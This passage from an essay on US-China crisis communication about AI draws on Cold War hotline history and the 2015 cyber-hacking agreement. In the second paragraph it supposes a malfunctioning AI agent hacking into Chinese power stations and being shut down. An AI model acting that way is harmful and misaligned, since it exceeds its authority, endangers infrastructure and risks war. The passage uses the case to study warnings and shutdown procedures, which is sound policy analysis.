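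This is a good reason not to rely on a promise when a country would be in serious danger if it were broken, as it would be if a rival gained a decisive lead from a secret training run. It is a weaker objection to a warning, because the side that receives one can often use it without trusting the sender. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the carriers and could see where the aircraft went, so the Soviets could check his account.

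Suppose an AI agent belonging to a company in Texas malfunctions and starts hacking into Chinese power stations. Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. If Washington calls to say that the agent is out of control, gives the addresses of its servers and promises to shut it down within an hour, Beijing can block those addresses and see whether the attack stops, even if it doesn't believe the explanation. Washington could also be lying to cover a deliberate operation, but the excuse would be less convincing if it used it again.

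Shared expectations can help other countries too. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20 countries endorsed the same rule on commercial hacking that Obama and Xi had agreed to. When the United States accused China in 2018 of breaking it, Britain could complain that China had broken its word to Britain as well. This made it harder for China to present the dispute as a purely American grievance, though it didn't stop the hacking.

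*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Warnings also have to reach the right office to be useful. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, having notified Russia weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers brought Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

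Washington and Moscow reduced this risk by testing their own hotline every hour. The American operators sometimes sent passages from Shakespeare as test messages. The United States and China could test their AI channel in the same way, so each would soon know if the other had stopped answering.
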